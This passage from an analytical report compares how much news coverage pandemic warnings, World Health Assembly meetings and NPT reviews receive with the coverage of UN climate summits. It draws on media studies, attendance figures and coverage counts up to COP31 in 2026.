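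Event 201 was less newsworthy at the time, because its scenario was fictional and experts had run similar exercises before. It became famous in late January 2020, when people online claimed that the organisers had predicted or planned the pandemic, and the centre issued a statement denying that it had made a prediction. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of either warning before that month. A simple search for "Event 201" would greatly overstate the attention it received in 2019, because most of the writing about it came later.

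These two warnings and the Board's report appeared within six weeks, but they were not independent. An editor who had run a story in September on how unprepared the world was had little reason to run another in October.

### What makes an outbreak news

Health normally gets a small share of the news. Pew Research Center found that it made up 3.6 percent of American news coverage from January 2007 to June 2008, about half as much as crime. The largest share of this health coverage, 41.7 percent, was about specific diseases and conditions. The environment received only 1.7 percent of news coverage, so the amount of everyday environmental news can't explain why climate summits get more coverage than health assemblies.

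An outbreak changes these proportions quickly. Shih, Wijaya and Brossard (2008) found that New York Times coverage of mad cow disease, West Nile virus and avian flu depended heavily on events, rising with newly identified cases and government actions. *Framing public epidemic hazards* (tjshih, 2008), a blog post on the study, highlights a result that the study did not emphasise. Environmental issues go through a "maintenance" stage of fairly stable coverage, but these epidemics did not. If that holds more generally, a climate summit adds to a story that newspapers are already following, whereas a pandemic report in a quiet year has to start a new one.

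Coverage depends on more than the number of deaths. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, but American coverage soared only after doctors in Dallas diagnosed a patient on 30 September 2014. In the week of 12 October, CNN, MSNBC and Fox News mentioned Ebola more often than COVID-19 in any week of its first six months, according to RealClearPublicAffairs' *At Its Media Peak Ebola Got More Television News Coverage Than Covid-19* (2020). Journalists became uneasy, and the Associated Press advised its editors not to report merely suspected cases, as *Don't Blame CNN for the Ebola Panic* (2014) recounts.

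Television coverage of Ebola fell even faster than it had risen. In *Ebola Coverage On TV News Plummeted After Midterms*, Gertz counted nearly 1,000 segments on the disease in the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2014 and fewer than 50 in the two weeks after, a drop from about 250 a week to under 25. Gertz, writing for Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, blamed Republicans for making Ebola a campaign theme and television news for going along with it. But the last person diagnosed in the United States left hospital a week after the vote, so the end of the domestic outbreak may explain much of the drop, even though people were still dying of Ebola in West Africa.

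Two studies differ on how closely press coverage followed the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. In *Pandemic Public Health Paradox*, Reintjes, Das and colleagues (2016) compared cases, deaths and news reports in Germany, Spain, Denmark, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom. Coverage peaked in all five countries between 27 April and 3 May 2009, when WHO raised its alert level twice in three days. Deaths peaked between late October and mid-December, when newspapers were covering the pandemic much less. By contrast, *Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany* (2015) plots 15,353 newspaper articles against weekly cases, and both peak in mid-November.

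The choice of outlets probably accounts for most of the disagreement. For Germany, Reintjes and colleagues used one evening television bulletin, two national newspapers and a news magazine, and kept only items that were mainly about the disease. The other study included regional newspapers and counted every article that matched its search terms, apart from duplicates. A national editor may tire of a pandemic by June, while a local paper still has to report school closures and the start of vaccinations in November. The national outlets seem the better guide to attention to a distant danger. Neither study supports the idea that coverage depends on deaths alone, since even the German newspapers published their first articles when the country had hardly any cases.

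Attention to Zika in the United States peaked twice in 2016, according to *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States*, a study of television, online news and visits to Wikipedia. The first peak came in early February, when WHO raised an international alert, and the second in August, during the Olympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. The Games were scheduled years in advance, so a planned event can draw attention to a disease. But they also brought athletes and spectators to a country where the virus was spreading, and a meeting of health officials doesn't create a similar risk of infection.

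| Outbreak and outlets | When coverage peaked | What happened then | World Health Assembly that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, selected outlets in five European countries | 27 April to 3 May 2009 | WHO raised its alert level twice | 18–22 May |
| H1N1, German newspapers | Mid-November 2009 | Cases peaked and vaccination was under way | 18–22 May |
| Ebola, American cable news | Week of 12 October 2014 | Two nurses caught the disease in Dallas | 19–24 May |
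| Zika, American television and online news | Early February and August 2016 | WHO raised an alert; the Olympics took place in Rio | 23–28 May |

### The World Health Assembly

Nobody seems to have counted coverage of the World Health Assembly as Meier did for the NPT, but the dates in the table allow a rough test. The 2009 Assembly was well timed to draw attention because H1N1 was spreading. WHO had even shortened the meeting from nine days to five so that officials could return to fighting the virus. Yet Reintjes and colleagues record no peak for that week in any of the five countries they studied. The 2016 Assembly fell between the two Zika peaks.

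The German study is a possible exception, because it shows a rise in coverage in the week after the 2009 Assembly. However, it attributes the rise to WHO's declaration of a pandemic, which came two weeks later, on 11 June, so its week numbers may be wrong. A study of peaks would also miss a small increase, and none of these studies searched for the Assembly by name, so they measure attention to the issue rather than to the meeting. They do suggest that WHO affected news coverage when it raised an alarm, which could happen at any time, but had little effect when its members held their scheduled meetings.

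The Assembly did make news on other grounds. Taiwan first attended as an observer in 2009, and WHO stopped inviting it from 2017, which gave reporters a yearly dispute with China to write about. In 2015 Angela Merkel came to Geneva and told the delegates to learn from Ebola. In 2017 the Assembly elected Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus as WHO's first African director-general, after a campaign in which an adviser to a rival accused him of having covered up cholera epidemics in Ethiopia. The biggest story about the 2018 Assembly came more than a month after it closed, when the New York Times reported that American delegates had threatened Ecuador over a resolution in favour of breastfeeding. Each story involved a quarrel, an election or a crisis that readers could follow without knowing how WHO works.

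In May 2011 the official committee reviewing the International Health Regulations, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, told the World Health Assembly that the world was ill-prepared for a severe influenza pandemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board gave much the same warning in 2019. The 2011 warning drew little attention outside specialist circles, although the evidence for this is impressionistic. The timing was poor because H1N1 had turned out milder than many feared, and critics were asking whether WHO had exaggerated the threat. In the German sample, 7 percent of the articles from the main phase of the pandemic criticised official decisions or communication, compared with 11 of the 16 from its last weeks in August 2010.

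Reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have attracted even less notice. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its members have reviewed it about every five years since 1980. It has no inspectors, so its reviews produce no findings against particular countries like those that keep Iran in reports on the NPT. The conference of late 2001 should have drawn more attention, since it opened weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed four people in the United States. It broke down on its last day when the American delegation proposed ending the talks on verification. Counting how many articles about the letters, one of the biggest stories of the year, mentioned the conference would be a good test of whether a crisis draws attention to a meeting on the same subject, but no such count seems to exist.

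### Panic and neglect

In the foreword to the 2019 report, Brundtland and As Sy wrote that the world had for too long allowed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts when a threat is serious and forget about them when it subsides. Ross told Devex that after every major outbreak since SARS, a lot of money had gone into the response and then disappeared. Quartz also wrote that countries mobilise against infectious diseases only after they arrive, citing the United States, which appointed an Ebola coordinator and spent billions of dollars once the disease had become a threat.

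The phrase resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, but it describes government action rather than public attention. Børge Brende, the president of the World Economic Forum, suggested a link between the two in remarks that appear in GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*. He wrote that people tend to regard the risks they know from experience or the media as the most threatening, and that risks that are "not directly ahead tend to go unnoticed". If he is right, politicians and editors lose interest for much the same reasons.

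American budgets support the Board's account fairly well. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola in December 2014, after a year of heavy news coverage of the disease. But the regular federal grants that help states and cities prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, and the drop was larger after adjusting for inflation. Several governments, including those of the United States, France and the United Kingdom, had stockpiled health equipment but often cut their stocks after the 2009 pandemic to save money.

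But the neglect was never complete, and some of the work began without a panic. The Global Health Security Agenda, a group of nearly 70 countries and organisations working to detect and control outbreaks, began in early 2014, before Ebola was in the news. After the Ebola epidemic, WHO created a permanent emergencies programme, and in 2017 several governments and foundations set up a coalition to fund new vaccines. South Korea, which had a large outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, contained its next imported case in 2018. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) came out of the response to Ebola and lasted until 2026, when it presented a final report, as World Health Summit's *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report* describes.

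Peters and Hogwood likewise found that American federal agencies stayed active after public concern had peaked. An organisation has staff who defend its existence, but a stockpile of ageing masks has few defenders and costs money every year. The cycle of panic and neglect therefore describes emergency funds and stockpiles better than it describes institutions.

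## How much coverage climate meetings add

In 2024 Jakob Lochner, Annika Stechemesser and Leonie Wenz published an estimate of how much UN climate summits add to newspaper coverage of climate change. Lochner explains in *Protests spark media attention about climate change*, a summary for general readers, that they wanted to know which events lead newspapers to write about the climate, and for how long.

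The researchers collected almost nine million print and online articles that nine German newspapers and magazines published between 1990 and 2021. The nine included national dailies such as Die Welt, regional papers such as the Hamburger Abendblatt and weeklies such as Der Spiegel. A search for climate terms found 90,515 articles, including some that mentioned the subject only in passing. They then calculated climate change's share of each newspaper's coverage for each week.

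Climate articles made up an average of 1.56 percent of each newspaper's articles. Dividing all climate articles by the total number of articles gives a share nearer 1 percent. The average is higher because it gives each newspaper equal weight, and Die Zeit, a weekly that publishes far fewer articles than a daily, had a share of 2.79 percent.

The next step was a panel regression, a method that follows several newspapers over many weeks and estimates how much their coverage changes around each event. In simplified form, the equation is:

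$S_{j,w} = \nu_j + \eta_y + \sum_{l=-3}^{5} \gamma_l C_{w-l} + \text{other terms} + \varepsilon_{j,w}$

$S_{j,w}$ is the climate share of newspaper *j* in week *w*. The constant $\nu_j$ accounts for lasting differences between newspapers, such as Die Zeit always writing more about the climate than the Hamburger Abendblatt. $\eta_y$ accounts for anything that affected all the newspapers in a given year, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. $C$ is 1 in the week a COP opens and 0 in every other week, so each $\gamma_l$ is the extra coverage *l* weeks after the opening, or before it if *l* is negative. Other terms estimate the extra coverage around protests, heat waves and several more kinds of event in the same way, and account for elections, foreign disasters and slow trends. $\varepsilon_{j,w}$ is the variation left over.

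Most COPs take place in November or December, so a rise in climate coverage every autumn could look like an effect of the summits. The results held when the researchers controlled for the season, and also when they removed duplicate articles.

### What a summit adds

A COP raised the share of articles about climate change by 0.80 percentage points in its opening week, an increase of about half over the usual level. A newspaper that publishes 1,000 articles a week would run about 24 on climate change that week instead of the usual 16 or so. Coverage began to rise a week before the summit, was highest during its two weeks and stayed above normal for two more. Over all five weeks, the increases add up to 2.6 points, or 26 extra articles for the same newspaper. None of the other events added nearly as much.

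| Event | Added to the climate share, in percentage points | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| COP | 0.80 in the opening week; 2.6 over five weeks | 1.03 |
| IPCC publication | 0.61 in the week itself; 1.1 over two weeks | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall in Germany | 0.88 over two weeks | 0.62 |
| New German climate law | 0.14 in the week itself; 0.53 over four weeks | 1.73 |
| Climate protest | 0.17 in the week itself; 0.49 over four weeks | 3.34 |
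| G7/G8 summit | 0.27 in the week itself | 0.17 |
| Heat wave in Germany | 0.23 in the week itself | 0.18 |

An IPCC publication, the nearest climate equivalent of a GPMB report, added 1.1 points over two weeks, less than half as much as a COP. Almost half of that increase came in the week before publication, so German newspapers evidently began covering the report before it was released.

These results can be compared with Meier's count of articles on NPT review conferences. The nine German titles averaged about 580 articles a week each, so a typical COP brought each of them roughly 15 extra climate articles. Meier's six newspapers averaged 14.5 articles on the 1995 review conference and 2.2 on the 2015 one. The 1995 conference, the best covered in his series, therefore got about as much coverage as a typical COP, and the 2015 conference, the least covered, got about a seventh as much. COPs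 are also held five times as often. The comparison is rough because the German search included online articles and passing mentions, and Meier's may not have. But the gap between a COP and the 2015 conference is too large for differences in method to explain fully.

### The attention ratio

Lochner and his colleagues divided the extra coverage of climate change in the week of an event by the extra coverage of the event itself. An attention ratio above 1 means the event prompted climate articles that did not mention it, like the coral reef feature imagined earlier, while a ratio below 1 means many articles about the event did not mention climate change.

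For COPs the ratio was 1.03. In a newspaper with 1,000 articles a week, that means about eight more articles on climate change and about eight more on the summit, and most of these are presumably the same articles. In the opening week, at least, climate summits increased coverage of climate change almost entirely through articles about the summits themselves. If nuclear reviews work the same way, a conference that newspapers ignore will add very little coverage of nuclear weapons.

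G7 and G8 summits had a ratio of only 0.17. They added about 16 articles per 1,000 on the summit but fewer than three on climate change, because the leaders also discussed many other things. A famous meeting with climate change on its agenda is therefore a poor substitute for a meeting on climate change alone. IPCC publications had a ratio of 1.31, so they prompted some climate articles that did not mention the IPCC.

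Protests had the highest ratio, 3.34, partly because the denominator is tiny, at about one extra article on the protest in every 2,000. Lochner suggests that protests also prompt journalists to write about climate change more generally, which may well be right. The search counted an article as protest coverage only if it named a protest group and also contained a protest term and a climate term. A report on children marching for the climate that did not name the organisers would have counted as a climate article but not as a protest article, which pushes the ratio up. In absolute terms, a protest added about a fifth as much climate coverage in its week as the opening of a COP.

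### Attention that grew

The researchers also analysed three decades separately and found that COPs had a much larger effect in the last one. The opening week of a COP added 0.56 points between 1992 and 2001, 0.51 between 2002 and 2011, and 1.4 between 2012 and 2021. The summits took place about once a year throughout, so a regular date cannot explain why their effect almost tripled.

Other scheduled events also came to add more climate coverage over time. IPCC publications had no measurable effect in the first decade but added 0.80 points in the second and 1.14 in the third. G7 and G8 summits slightly reduced climate coverage in the 1990s, probably because their other business crowded it out, but added 0.79 points in the most recent decade.

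However, COPs were the only events in the study that measurably raised climate coverage in the first decade, when there was very little of it. *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, 2013) found that in most countries the subject took up around 0.2 percent of newspaper articles or less in the 1990s. German newspapers may have published more than that, but an extra 0.56 percentage points was probably still a large increase. The attention COPs receive has therefore partly grown over time, but the press does not seem to have ignored them early on.

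The growth was also uneven. In the second decade, the average effect of a COP on coverage in the German newspapers was no larger than in the 1990s, even though that decade included a sharp worldwide rise in climate coverage from late 2006 and the Copenhagen summit of 2009, one of the most heavily covered of all. Greater interest in a subject therefore does not necessarily increase coverage of every meeting about it.

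### Beyond Germany

Germany is atypical because it hosted climate summits in 1995, 1999, 2001 and 2017, and editors usually take more interest in a summit at home. For example, when Indonesia hosted the 2007 summit in Bali, its newspapers gave climate change 3.2 times as much attention as in the six months before and after, according to Schmidt and colleagues. In the other countries they studied, attention rose by a factor of 1.4 on average. The German results hold when the researchers leave out any single event, but that test never removes all the home summits at once.

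Schmidt and colleagues studied 37 newspapers in 27 countries, including Algeria, Brazil, China and Papua New Guinea, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 0.62 percent of articles were about climate change. The share was 1.4 percent in Australia but only a quarter to a third of a percent in India, Israel, Mexico and Brunei. Coverage peaked around COPs, above all Copenhagen, so the German pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to Germany. However, the researchers identified these peaks by looking at the monthly figures and did not estimate what coverage would have been without the summits.

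A 2014 article led by Schäfer statistically tested what drives climate coverage in Australia, Germany and India. Schmidt, Schäfer and Ivanova (2013) summarise the results in *Climate Change Coverage*. UN climate summits and the activities of large environmental groups strongly increased coverage in all three countries. Extreme weather had an effect only in Germany, probably because of the major floods of 2002. IPCC assessments also raised coverage only in Germany, so the 1.1 points in the later German study may not apply elsewhere. This seriously limits the evidence on scheduled expert reports, whereas summits have raised coverage in every country where researchers have tested for the effect.

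Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues (2021) also covered the United States and South Africa in *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres*. They counted climate articles in two newspapers in each of four countries from July 2012 to December 2019, using a trained classifier and manual checks to remove those that mentioned climate change only in passing. During the weeks of a COP, the two papers in each country together published more climate articles a week than usual: about 14 more in India, 13 in Germany, 11 in the United States and two in South Africa. Compared with the average week in their data, coverage more than doubled in Germany and South Africa and rose by about 60 percent in India and the United States.

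Wozniak and colleagues found that coverage quickly returned to its earlier patterns after each conference, with the possible exception of the Paris summit of 2015. American and Indian newspapers wrote more about climate change after Paris than before. But this comparison covers all the weeks before and after the summit, so the increase may partly reflect other events, including Donald Trump's election and his decision to leave the Paris Agreement. German and South African newspapers showed no lasting increase that the researchers could attribute to Paris.

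All these studies deal with newspapers, and none of them goes beyond 2021. Television and more recent summits need separate evidence.

### Belém and Antalya

Climate summits still raise coverage, but from a lower level than a few years ago, and in French broadcasting the increase is much smaller than it used to be. COP30 took place in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado, which tracks newspaper coverage of climate change worldwide, counted 23 percent more articles that month than in October. Coverage rose by 48 percent in Latin America and 25 percent in the European Union, but only 9 percent in North America, and it fell in Africa and the Middle East. MeCCO's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025) also reports that the worldwide total was 24 percent lower than in November 2024, when Baku hosted the previous summit.

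The second comparison reflects a general decline in newspaper coverage of climate change rather than a loss of COP30's appeal. Coverage in October was already 23 percent lower than a year earlier, according to MeCCO's *A crucial turning point* (2025), so the rise from October to November must have been about the same in both years, roughly a quarter.

Comparing a summit month with the month before can also mislead. MeCCO's *The real mask-to-mask climate negotiations* (2021) shows no rise in coverage from October 2021 to November, when COP26 met in Glasgow, because coverage was already high in October. Coverage that November was 81 percent higher than in November 2020, when there was no summit because the pandemic had delayed COP26.

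American television did not contribute to the rise in coverage in 2025. Covering Climate Now's *COP30 Moves Ahead Without the US* reports that no American television network sent reporters to Belém. The group encourages journalists to report more on the climate, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but any network could easily have refuted the claim if it were false.

Overall climate coverage fell again in 2025, by 14 percent according to the SPIKE Center's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), although fires destroyed whole neighbourhoods of Los Angeles that year. In the first eight months of 2026 it was 25 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). When COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, newspapers were therefore paying much less attention to climate change than they had two years before.

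Nearly 4,000 journalists from more than 190 countries still got accreditation for COP31, according to the Turkish government figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 draws nearly 4,000 journalists to Antalya* (2026). Accreditation is a weak measure of coverage because it doesn't show how much anyone published.

The best count so far comes from France, where the campaign group QuotaClimat examined news programmes on ten television channels and eight radio stations. Environmental subjects filled 4.7 percent of airtime during COP31, a little under three minutes an hour, compared with 7.6 percent during COP28 in 2023. Torrente (2026), in *COP31 : jamais la radio et la télévision n'ont aussi peu parlé d'environnement*, reports that environmental coverage rose by 45 percent during COP28, 71 percent during COP29, 35 percent during COP30 and 13 percent during COP31.

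These percentages imply that ordinary environmental coverage in French broadcasting fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2026, from 5.2 to 4.2 percent of airtime. The amount that the summit added fell by more than three quarters, from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5 at COP31. This differs from the pattern in newspapers, where COP30 still raised coverage by about the same proportion as earlier summits, even though general coverage had shrunk.

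The 13 percent figure depends heavily on the period of comparison. In the week before COP31, the environment received only 2.6 percent of airtime, one of the lowest figures since the start of 2025. The American midterm elections took place that week and may have crowded it out. Coverage during the summit was about 80 percent higher than in that week, so Torrente must have used a longer baseline. That seems the better choice, because some of the rise from an unusually low week would be a return to normal coverage rather than an effect of the summit.

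The number of broadcast segments that mentioned the COP itself also fell, by 54 percent between COP30 and COP31. Public broadcasters produced almost nine in ten of the segments on COP31, so people who relied on private channels would have heard very little about it. QuotaClimat campaigns for more environmental coverage, but its figures cover the same 18 outlets at each summit, and 16 of them gave the environment less time than during COP28.

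The summit became a bigger story at the end. The talks ran two days over, and at least 32 countries, including the members of the European Union, rejected the main political text because it did not mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) describes extensive coverage around the world and collects editorials and commentary from several countries, much of it calling the summit a failure. Carbon Brief, a specialist climate publication, was looking for reactions and did not count them, so its article is not evidence that the late coverage made up for the quiet fortnight before it. But QuotaClimat stopped counting on 22 November, the last weekend of the talks, and much of this commentary appeared from the 23rd onwards. If French broadcasters also took up the story that week, the summit added more coverage than the 13 percent suggests.

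## How the meetings themselves differ

A climate summit is much larger than a nuclear review or a health assembly. For COP31, 92,934 people registered to attend in person, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). They included 18,812 government delegates, 3,645 members of the media and more than 14,000 guests of the host country. Another 16,726 had "overflow" badges, which go to people outside the official delegations. Final attendance is usually lower than these provisional figures. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) gives 56,118 registrations but a final attendance of 42,618. A similar drop would leave COP31 with about 71,000 people, fewer than attended COP28 in Dubai.

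NPT conferences are much smaller. The United Nations' *Provisional List of Participants* (2022) gives 213 names for the 24 countries from Albania to Denmark, or about nine each. If all 191 parties had sent that many people, the 2022 conference would have had roughly 1,700 delegates, less than a tenth of the number of government delegates at COP31. China sent 13 people to the 2022 NPT conference and registered 1,021 for COP31.

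The World Health Assembly is somewhere in between. Irwin (2020), in *Reforming the World Health Assembly*, put its attendance at over 4,000, or about 20 people per member state. The totals in *Does global health governance walk the talk?* give an average national delegation of only about seven people between 1948 and 2021, so either delegations have grown a good deal or many of the 4,000 belong to other organisations.

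| | NPT Review Conference | World Health Assembly | GPMB launch | COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every five years; next in 2031 | Every year | About once a year until 2026 | Every year |
| Length | Four weeks | Six days in 2026 | One day | Twelve days, often with overtime |
| Place | New York since 1995 | Geneva | Varies; New York in 2019 | A new host country most years |
| Highest rank | Ministers from four countries in 2026 | A president and a prime minister in 2026 | A former prime minister in 2019 | 96 leaders in 2026, by the host's count |
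| People | About nine per delegation in 2022 | More than 4,000 | 15 board members; no participant list | 42,618 in 2025; 92,934 registered in 2026 |
| Journalists | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 3,645 registered in 2026 |
| Access | Open meetings webcast; some bodies private | Webcast in six languages | Public report | Many talks closed; large public area |
| Result in a sentence | If it agrees or collapses | Seldom | Yes, a death toll in 2019 | Sometimes |

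COPs differ from the other meetings in almost every row of the table, so the table can't show which difference matters. To find out, we need to work out how each feature would lead to news stories, then look for meetings that have one feature without the others.

### Frequency and length

An annual meeting gives a newspaper a reason to keep a specialist. The reporter knows the negotiators, the editor has budgeted for the trip, and they can run a story on whether governments kept last year's promises. The next NPT review won't take place until 2031 (Global Issues, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026), and by then many of the journalists who covered the last one will have changed jobs. But editors also value rarity, and the football World Cup doesn't lose coverage because it happens only every four years.

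The 1995 NPT conference got about as many articles per newspaper as a typical COP adds in Germany, so a meeting held every five years can still become news. NPT members also hold preparatory sessions in most of the years between reviews, and these are even more obscure than the reviews. Frequency mainly affects total coverage. With five COPs for every NPT review, the reviews would get a fifth as much coverage as COPs even if each meeting got the same amount.

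A long meeting is expensive to cover and has many days with nothing to report. The United Nations' conference web page, *NPT 2026* (2026), lists press briefings on 24 April, 27 April and 22 May. A newspaper that sent a reporter to New York for the whole meeting would have paid for more than three weeks there between the second and third briefings. COPs last almost two weeks, but they are scheduled so that reporters have something to cover near the start. In Antalya, the leaders spoke on the third and fourth days.

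Length probably makes little difference, though. All five conferences in Meier's count lasted about four weeks, but the number of articles in the six newspapers ranged from 13 for one conference to 87 for another. The World Health Assembly took six days in 2026, and being shorter has not made it better known.

### The rank of those attending

A president's speech is news in the president's own country regardless of its content, and the reporters who travel with presidents have to file stories. Al-Monitor's *World leaders speak at COP31 climate conference* (2026) is a Reuters story made up of quotations from the speeches of 11 November, so neither its writers nor its readers needed to understand the negotiations.

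The Turkish environment ministry expected leaders from 95 countries and seven international organisations, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *COP31'e 6 kıtadan 102 lider katılıyor* (2026) ("102 leaders from six continents to attend COP31"). President Erdogan later said 96 leaders had come, according to EconoTimes' *Erdogan Says Türkiye Hosted 96 Leaders During COP31 in Antalya* (2026). Both figures come from the host government, which wanted the summit to look important, and "leader" may include some vice-presidents. Nearly 300 ministers were also due to attend, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Antalya prepares to host 85 world leaders at COP31*.

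No head of state attended the 2026 NPT conference. These meetings don't usually draw prominent politicians, but attendance was noticeably lower than in previous cycles, according to Elbahtimy's *The 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Of the five recognised nuclear powers, only France and the United Kingdom sent someone of ministerial rank. Japan, whose prime minister attended in 2022, sent a more junior representative. The American delegation was the first not led by a Senate-confirmed ambassador with NPT experience, according to the Arms Control Association's *Future of Nonproliferation Treaty on the Line at the 11th Review Conference* (2026), published shortly before the conference opened.

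The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) also describes smaller delegations than usual, and says that only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. In 2022, foreign ministers led four delegations from the first 24 countries in the alphabet alone (Argentina, Belgium, Canada and Denmark). A head of delegation does not always give the opening statement, so the two counts are not exactly comparable, but the decline is too large for that difference to explain.

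However, the low rank of delegates is partly a result of low expectations. The European Leadership Network says that pessimism prevailed before the meeting began, and a foreign minister has little reason to fly to New York for a probable failure. Editors could see the same prospects. Even if coverage closely tracked the attendance of ministers, this would not show whether ministers attracted the coverage or whether low expectations kept both ministers and journalists away.

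### The host city and the journalists

COPs move to a different country each year, and the host country's press treats the summit as a domestic story. Climate coverage in Indonesian newspapers more than tripled during the 2007 Bali summit. According to the media list for COP30 in Brazil, three Brazilian broadcasters, Empresa Brasil de Comunicação, TV Cultura and TV Liberal, registered 304 people between them. Reuters and Bloomberg registered 42 each, the Associated Press 32, the BBC 20 and the New York Times nine. The choice of host can also make news before the meeting opens. Turkey and Australia both wanted to host COP31, and only in the closing days of COP30 did they agree that Turkey would host it and Australia would run the negotiations.

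The meetings also draw people from the host country. In Antalya, 221,326 people visited the Green Zone, an exhibition area open to everyone, in six days, according to TRT Haber's *COP31 rekora gidiyor* ("COP31 is heading for a record"). Most were presumably Turkish, so the number is better evidence of public interest within Turkey than worldwide.

The NPT conference has no such variety. It met at UN headquarters in New York from 27 April to 22 May in 2026, and in the same building on the same dates in 2015, according to the United Nations' *2015 NPT Review Conference*. New York has the advantage that many news organisations already keep a correspondent at the UN. But that correspondent also has to cover the Security Council, which meets in the same building and may be discussing a war.

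The number of accredited journalists does little to explain coverage, because editors send reporters to meetings they already expect to cover. It is also an unreliable sign of how much coverage a meeting gets. COP30 had 3,920 media registrations, possibly the most of any COP summit, yet newspapers worldwide wrote less about climate change that month than during the previous summit. "Media" is also a loose category, and at COP30 it included 13 people from TikTok and eight from YouTube.

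### Open and closed sessions

Secrecy cannot explain why NPT conferences get little coverage. UNODA's *Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a press advisory, offered journalists a gallery in the General Assembly Hall, a briefing with the president on the opening afternoon and a live webcast of all open meetings. Campaigners could also attend if they applied for accreditation and then registered, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2026 NPT Review Conference*.

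The public debate also contained plenty of conflict. Elbahtimy reports that governments used their right of reply, a short slot for answering another country's speech, 34 times in the general debate of 2026, compared with five times in 2022. In one exchange, China called Japan a "nuclear threshold state", meaning a country that could build a bomb quickly. Three subsidiary bodies later discussed disarmament, regional issues and the review process in private, Elbahtimy explains, so the public could not see the bargaining that followed the debate.

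Climate negotiators also bargain behind closed doors, but a COP draws many other people who want to talk to the press. Reporters who can't get into the room can interview someone who has just left it. Carbon Brief counted more than 12,000 observers at COP30, most of them from campaign groups, charities and lobbies. The organisers of COP31 in Antalya approved 159 pavilions, where countries and groups hold their own events. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the media centre there had television and radio studios and space for 5,000 journalists.

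The World Health Assembly is arguably the most open of the three. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) offered a live webcast with interpretation in six languages. A webcast makes a meeting cheaper to cover but doesn't give editors a reason to cover it.

### A result that fits in a sentence

Newspapers need a result they can summarise in a headline, but a simple result is not enough to attract coverage. At the 1995 NPT conference, governments made the treaty permanent, and the conference got the most coverage in Meier's series. In 2010 the New York Times described the outcome in nine words. The thirteen steps of 2000 are hard to summarise, but that conference's main commitment, that the nuclear powers would eliminate their arsenals, fits easily into a headline. Newspapers still wrote little about it, perhaps because editors didn't believe the nuclear powers would do it.

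A breakdown is also easy to summarise. The headline "Nuclear talks collapse" would have fit 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026, although it becomes less newsworthy with repetition. The consequences are harder to explain, because the treaty stays in force whether or not its members agree on a document. At a COP, the failure at least concerns something readers can picture, such as whether the text mentions fossil fuels.

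The World Health Assembly has the opposite problem. It adopts resolutions on dozens of subjects in under a week, so no single sentence describes what it does. The 2025 Pandemic Agreement was an exception, but an accurate headline would still have had to add that governments could not sign it yet.

### Nuclear meetings with presidents

Climate and nuclear meetings deal with different dangers, and that difference may matter more than any of these features. It therefore helps to compare nuclear meetings with each other. Barack Obama hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium away from terrorists. Forty-seven countries took part, and most sent a president or prime minister. The press called it the largest gathering of world leaders hosted by an American president since 1945. Three more summits followed, in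 Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

The Dutch hosts prepared for 58 leaders, 5,000 delegates and 3,000 journalists at a two-day meeting. Not many more journalists registered for COP31. Bergstrom found that editorial writers and experts seldom wrote about nuclear terrorism, so the subject can't have been the attraction. Openness can't have been the attraction either, because in 2010 the Washington Post's Dana Milbank devoted a column to how little the White House had allowed reporters to see.

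However, much of the coverage was about other subjects. At the first summit, journalists reported Ukraine's promise to give up its highly enriched uranium, but also Obama's talks with the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, about sanctions on Iran. In Seoul, a microphone picked up Obama telling Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, that he would have more flexibility on missile defence after his re-election, and this became the main story of the summit in the American press. The meeting in The Hague opened six days after Russia annexed Crimea, and G7 leaders used it to suspend Russia from the G8. In 2016, reporters asked Obama about Donald Trump's suggestion that Japan and South Korea might acquire nuclear weapons.

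The presidents therefore drew press coverage to the meeting, but not necessarily to its subject. The German study found a similar pattern for climate change at G7 and G8 summits. No count comparable to Meier's seems to exist for the Nuclear Security Summits, so their attention ratio is unknown. Counting how many articles on the meeting in The Hague mentioned nuclear material would be an easy way to estimate it.

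After 2016 the leaders stopped meeting, and the main regular gathering on the subject became a conference of ministers at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. It has met in 2016, 2020 and 2024 and is almost unknown outside the field. Nobody appears to have counted its coverage either, but the contrast with the leaders' meetings is so large that exact figures probably wouldn't reverse it. The danger was the same and the agenda was similar, but the attendees were less senior, the meetings were less novel, and American interest in the project fell after Obama left office.

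### One number a year

The Doomsday Clock shows that a nuclear announcement can attract coverage without any political leaders taking part. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, first printed the Clock on its cover in 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and a panel of experts now decides each January how close to midnight to set the hands. On 27 January 2026 the panel moved them from 89 seconds to 85, the closest they have ever been.

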